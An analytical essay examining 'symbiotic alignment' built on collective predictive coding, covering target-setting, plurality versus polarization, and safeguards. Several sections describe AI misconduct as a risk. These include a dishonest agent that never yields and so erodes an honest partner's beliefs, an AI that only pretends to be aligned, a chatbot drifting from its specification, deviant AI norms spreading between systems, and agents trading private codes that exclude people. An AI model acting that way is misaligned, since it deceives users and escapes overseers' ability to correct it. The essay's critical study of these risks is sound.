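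Taniguchi had a partial precedent for this. In his January 2026 plenary talk, *Collective Predictive Coding and World Models in LLMs*, he reported that he and a colleague had used CPC to get reinforcement-learning agents to communicate without a shared reward. The result is relevant because humans and AI systems will not have identical rewards either.

Yusuke Hayashi, a researcher at the AI Alignment Network in Japan, describes the collective term as a force. According to *Hayashi Yusuke*, a profile from the Tokyo arts centre CCBT, he studies coexistence under "symbiotic alignment" with Taniguchi's theory as his guide. Hayashi and Sakamoto (2025) explain in *From Collective Predictive Coding to Human–AI Synergy* that an agent's changing beliefs can, under suitable assumptions, follow the same equation as a particle moved by forces and random jolts. Shared signs add another force. In *A New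 Mathematical Theory of Communication*, Hayashi (2025) compares the agents to glass beads settling at the bottom of a bottle, where the added force influences where they come to rest. He calls this force a soft constraint, and since humans and AI both shape the shared signs, each can influence the other through them. He adds that the collective term does not split into separate contributions from each agent, so a developer could not calculate it by examining one model alone.

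Adding rewards creates a problem that the naming game did not have. Prediction error and the two penalties on beliefs share a unit because all three derive from probabilities. Rewards have no such natural unit, so someone has to decide how much reward an agent should give up to move closer to the group. That choice sets the weight on the collective term and so determines how much autonomy the agents keep, because they ignore each other if the weight is tiny and conform if it is huge.

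### Who sets the target

With a fixed specification, developers write down what the AI should do, perhaps after consulting other people, and decide when to revise it. The AI fails when it departs from the specification. Under symbiotic alignment, humans and AI would form the target together, and any exchange between them could shift it. The abstract gives no test for failure, though its aims suggest two kinds of failure, a society that splits into hostile camps and one in which everybody comes to think alike.

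Suppose a developer tells a medical chatbot to attach a warning to every drug dose it gives. Users find the warnings tiresome, so the developer's updates make the chatbot shorten them, and after a year people regard a dose without a warning as normal. The chatbot has failed to meet its specification, but by the standard of mutual adaptation, it and its users may simply have formed a new norm. Their agreement does not show whether the norm is safe.

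Developers often revise specifications and retrain models, so both approaches allow change. They differ over whether the AI's own behaviour may help change the standard by which people judge it. A designer could also combine them by listing a few things an AI may never do and leaving the rest to mutual adaptation. The abstract mentions no such list, and it describes the proposal as a move beyond "top-down constraints".

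### Plurality and polarization

Taniguchi and his co-authors want plurality rather than universal agreement. They define plurality as "a stable multimodal distribution of shared beliefs", where "multimodal" means having several peaks. For example, some neighbourhoods in a town might treat fruit on overhanging branches as free for passers-by, while others treat it as the owner's. People agree within each neighbourhood, so the distribution across the town has two peaks. It is stable if neither custom is dying out.

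The distribution of worldviews in a bitterly divided country also has two peaks, however, and they can last for decades. Its shape therefore cannot distinguish plurality, the proposal's goal, from the polarization described as a problem. According to the abstract, the worldviews also "coexist through co-creative negotiation", so the distinction has to depend mainly on this condition. To test it, researchers would have to measure interactions between the camps, such as how often members of one accept a proposal from the other, and whether they respond to the evidence for it or only to who made it.

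It is also unclear why groups that keep talking would retain their separate worldviews. Hayashi has described simulations in which language models with conflicting opinions tended to neutralize each other's views in conversation, according to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter's *The 2nd Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report*. If people and AI affected each other in the same way, constant contact would reduce several worldviews to one unless someone protected the differences.

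The proposal's "gardeners", social mechanisms for fostering trust, might do that. The abstract lists them as future research, along with AI agents capable of co-creative learning.

### Related proposals

Other researchers have also proposed two-way alignment, in *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (Zeng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) and *Co-Alignment: Rethinking Alignment as Bidirectional Human-AI Cognitive Adaptation* (2025). Hamada (2026), in *共生概念の整理と AIアライメントの構想* ("Sorting out concepts of symbiosis and a plan for AI alignment"), welcomes Zeng and Zhao's acknowledgment that people can learn from AI. But he objects that they still treat agreement on values as the final goal, do not ask whether AI erodes human autonomy, and give people no right to leave the relationship. In his own sketch of symbiotic alignment, he treats friction between humans and AI as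 a sign of a healthy relationship.

*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of human–AI collaboration, describes a loop in which people teach an AI their goals while the AI's output influences their decisions and norms. In its example, a team of people and AI agents builds something in Minecraft and develops a shared understanding by using a tool for explaining what happened. This is evidence about learning to work together on a task that the team members already share.

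Hiroshi Yamakawa, an AI researcher at the University of Tokyo, makes a broader case in his Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto of June 2025. The group he chairs within the AI Alignment Network reproduces the manifesto's central sentence (Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, 2026). He believes humanity's most promising route to a sustainable future is to let humans, AIs and other intelligences "live in symbiosis and flourish together". Yamakawa starts from the view that humanity cannot fully control AI, a premise that Taniguchi's theory does not require. Taniguchi sits on the group's council, but this does not show that he shares Yamakawa's views on control.

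A commenter on the manifesto's online version, *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, objected that equal coexistence with superintelligent AI would first require solving the alignment or control problem. Another reader replied that the manifesto implies more work on control, does not promise equality, and also explores ways people might flourish if control fails. The objection applies to symbiotic alignment too, because mutual adaptation requires an AI that is willing to adapt and honest about what it knows.

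### Agreeing on words and agreeing on actions

CPC explains how a group comes to share signs, but people who agree on every sign can still want different things. Two sisters may agree that an operation is "dangerous", and even that one patient in fifty dies of it, when only one of them would choose to have it.

Yamakawa made a similar distinction at a Tokyo meeting in July 2025. According to the Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter, he expected views on facts to converge as evidence accumulates, but said that disputes over values need higher-level rules that let different value systems coexist. So even a leading advocate of living with AI does not expect values to converge the way names do.

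Taniguchi could reply that what people call something often determines how they act. If a company and its staff agree that answering messages at night is "work", the company owes them pay for it. But the word has this effect only because both sides already accept that people should be paid for working.

He could also point out that the 2026 objective includes each agent's rewards, so it takes account of what agents want. This is an advance on the naming game. But two farmers who want the same field will still want it after they agree where the boundary runs. Symbiotic alignment would need something like the preference-shifting rule in the simulation by Nomura, Tsubamoto and Horii, and a reason to accept the resulting compromises.

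### A player who never gives way

The naming game's guarantee assumes that both players follow the rules. In the earlier two-sign example, the joint evidence favoured sign 2 by two to one. Now let the speaker cheat by always proposing sign 1 and never accepting sign 2. The honest partner starts with sign 2 and, as the rule requires, accepts each proposal of sign 1 with probability 0.25. The probability that it still holds sign 2 after ten proposals is

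0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.056,

or about 6%. After it has switched, it never hears sign 2 again, so it never switches back. In honest play it would hold sign 2 two thirds of the time.

The cheat's own evidence has no effect on this result. It would be the same if the cheat had also seen strong evidence for sign 2. Better evidence on the honest side only causes delay. If that player's evidence favours sign 2 by k to 1, the probability of holding out through n proposals is

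(1 − 1/k)ⁿ.

With evidence of 100 to 1, the honest player has a 37% chance of rejecting 100 proposals in a row, but less than a 1% chance of rejecting 500. Software can make 500 proposals quickly. People may give in even sooner, since those in the 69-person experiment accepted about a fifth of the names that the rule would almost never accept. Someone with a one-in-five chance of accepting each proposal would reject ten in a row with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, however good their evidence was.

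The honest player cannot see the other player's evidence, so it cannot tell from the proposals alone whether that player is lying or honestly has strong evidence. An honest speaker whose evidence favoured sign 1 by two to one would propose it ten times in a row less than 2% of the time, so the repetition looks suspicious. But an honest speaker whose evidence favoured it by 99 to 1 would do so about 90% of the time.

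Researchers working on the theory recognise the problem. Hayashi began his talk by saying that one cannot presume humans and AI will only cooperate. He warned that shared signs can carry ethical norms but also allow manipulation if someone corrupts them. Hamada looks to biology for a remedy, since partnerships between species stay beneficial when the partners can detect and punish cheating. Bean plants cut the oxygen supply to root bacteria that stop providing nitrogen. Hamada compares an AI that only pretends to be aligned to a cleaner fish that cheats the larger fish it serves, and concludes that symbiosis without an immune system would be unstable.

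This is the right kind of answer, but it brings back some one-way control. A bean plant responds to the nitrogen it gets, and people would need an equally independent check on what an AI provides. They would also have to decide what counts as cheating. If AIs could renegotiate that definition, a dishonest one could wear it down in the same way as the sign.

Current methods have trouble with dishonesty too. *Objective Decoupling in Social Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that reinforcement learning from human feedback assumes people's ratings scatter randomly around a true value. Flattery, unreliable raters and deliberate manipulation all violate that assumption. Dishonest people are therefore a problem for both approaches, but a dishonest AI does more damage under mutual adaptation, where its proposals help set the target.

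### When one side is more persuasive

Even when both players are honest, one may do most of the persuading. Suppose a chatbot and its user argue sincerely about an economic policy. If the chatbot has a reply to every point and never tires, the user may give way because arguing back is hard, even when the user has the better evidence. The naming game doesn't model this, because the listener responds only to how well a proposal fits the listener's own perception.

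People can at least notice an open argument and look for the other side, which would be harder if the chatbot's view were hidden in answers about other things. But a conversation could change the user's opinion a lot while normally leaving the chatbot's parameters unchanged.

AI agents could also influence one another. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter reports that at the July 2025 meeting Kazuya Saginawa, who heads the data-science company bitgrit, warned that one AI's deviant behaviour could spread to others like a pandemic, because AI acts much faster than people do. If his prediction is right, a bad norm could take hold among AI systems before any human had a chance to reject it.

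People might not even be able to read the signs that such agents share. Hayashi notes that when one common type of neural network compresses data, people can interpret only part of the resulting code. He likens the rest to a private language. If AI agents began exchanging such codes, the codes could work well for the agents but leave people out of the negotiation.

One defence of the proposal is that one-way alignment does not stop AI from persuading people either. A theory that models influence in both directions at least gives researchers a reason to measure how much each side changes. Designers could also limit the AI's influence by giving human proposals extra weight. But the pair would then no longer reach the joint posterior, because the naming game reaches it only when both players' evidence counts in full.

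### Harmful norms and the choice of gardeners

A stable peak in the distribution of beliefs can form around a bad norm. A community that marries off girls at fourteen may be coherent and long-lasting, and may get on well with neighbours who forbid the practice. The abstract's definition would count this as plurality. Someone has to decide where toleration ends, and they cannot work that out from the distribution of beliefs.

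Hamada asks whether people should have a right to leave, meaning that life without AI would remain a practical option. Mitochondria, the parts of our cells that supply energy, descend from bacteria that once lived independently and can no longer leave, and he asks whether people should accept a relationship like that with AI. A similar right to leave would help people in harmful communities, since a norm that lasts only because nobody can get out deserves little respect. It would do less for a fourteen-year-old with nowhere to go.

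The gardeners would hold considerable power because, in Hayashi's picture, whoever shapes the shared signs influences what everyone comes to believe. At the July 2025 meeting, he also proposed what he called "cognitive warfare against AI" for cases where physically shutting down AI agents would be difficult. The Intelligence Symbiosis Chapter describes this as influencing the beliefs of groups of agents the way election campaigns influence voters. The theory treats both humans and AI as members who exchange signs, so a gardener who could do this to AI agents could try it on people.

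Every approach to alignment gives some people this sort of power. Developers who train models on human feedback choose the raters and write their instructions, and Hamada complains that such methods hide whose values the AI serves. Gardeners with a public role would be easier to hold to account.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, uses the same image in *⿻ Plurality & 6pack.care* but gives the gardener's role to people instead of AI. People "remain each other's gardeners", and each AI supports one local community without trying to expand. This would prevent any single gardener from steering a whole society. But the community that marries off girls at fourteen would still choose its own gardeners, and an outside body strong enough to overrule them could impose its own norms elsewhere. Hayashi says the shared signs need security, transparency and governance, but he does not say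 who should govern them.
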